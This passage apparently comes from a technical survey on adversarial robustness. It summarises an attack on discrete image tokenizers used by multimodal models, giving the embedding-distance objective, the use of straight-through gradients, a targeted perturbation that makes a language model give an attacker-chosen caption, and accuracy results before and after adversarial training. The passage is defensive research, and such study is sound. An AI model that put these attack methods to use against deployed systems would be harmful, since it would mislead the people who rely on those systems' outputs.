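Pixel rounding limits the attacker in a way that a learned encoder does not. With rounding, each pixel value must cross its own boundary and can move by at most ε. An encoder adds up the effects of many pixels. Suppose the first coordinate of h is a weighted sum of the 768 values in a patch of 16 × 16 colour pixels, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. At a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move it by

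768 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.24,

almost five times the distance to the boundary. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by less than 0.01. A token can therefore look stable under noise and still be easy to switch on purpose.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, attacked the encoders that produce such tokens for multimodal models, which process both images and text. Their attack maximises the total distance between the original and perturbed embeddings:

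maximise Σ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attack works on the embeddings before the tokeniser chooses the nearest codebook vectors, so it avoids that step, which has no useful gradient. It does not need the codebook, the correct label or the much larger model that receives the tokens. At larger budgets, it was often nearly as effective as an attack on the whole classifier. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also perturbed an image until its tokens matched those of another picture, which made a language model give a caption of the attacker's choice.

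Attacks on the complete system used the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the discrete step. The tokens gave no meaningful protection. UniTok, a tokeniser that can also classify images by comparing them with text, fell from 67.3% accuracy on ImageNet to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of 2/255. FuseLIP, a model for images and text that uses the tokeniser TiTok, fell from 93.6% to 2.6% at the same budget on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

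The remedy was adversarial training of the encoder. In each step, the attack looks for the perturbation that moves the embeddings furthest from those the original encoder gave the clean image, and training then reduces that distance. The codebook and the rest of the system do not change. Exact agreement is unnecessary, because embeddings in the same cell give the same token. These are the results for UniTok on ImageNet:

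| Budget in training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

The improved encoders withstand many attacks on the whole system, although they were trained without labels. The attack reduced the original UniTok's accuracy to zero, so it can evidently get through the discrete step. The best robust accuracy at 4/255 is still far below the 59.68% of the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench, which was trained for classification. As with rounded pixels, most of the robustness comes from adversarial training and little from discretisation.

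### Thermometer codes as an input format

Several later papers use thermometer codes for efficiency and accuracy rather than robustness to adversarial attacks. *FracBNN* (2020) mentions their history as a defence but uses them to feed images to a binary network, whose weights and activations take only two values. This lets the first layer run on the same simple hardware as the rest. Weightless networks also need binary inputs. *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* (2022) explains that ordinary binary numbers suit them badly because the first bit of an 8-bit value carries much information and the last is almost noise, yet the network assigns bits to its memory tables at random. *nanoML for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) calls thermometer encoding the state of the art for such inputs. *Implementation and Analysis of Thermometer Encoding in DWN FPGA Accelerators* (2025)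 examines the extra circuitry needed to convert sensor readings, and *BitLogic* (2026) compares encoders by accuracy and circuit size. When Coutinho and colleagues attacked weightless networks, extra thresholds made the networks easier to fool.
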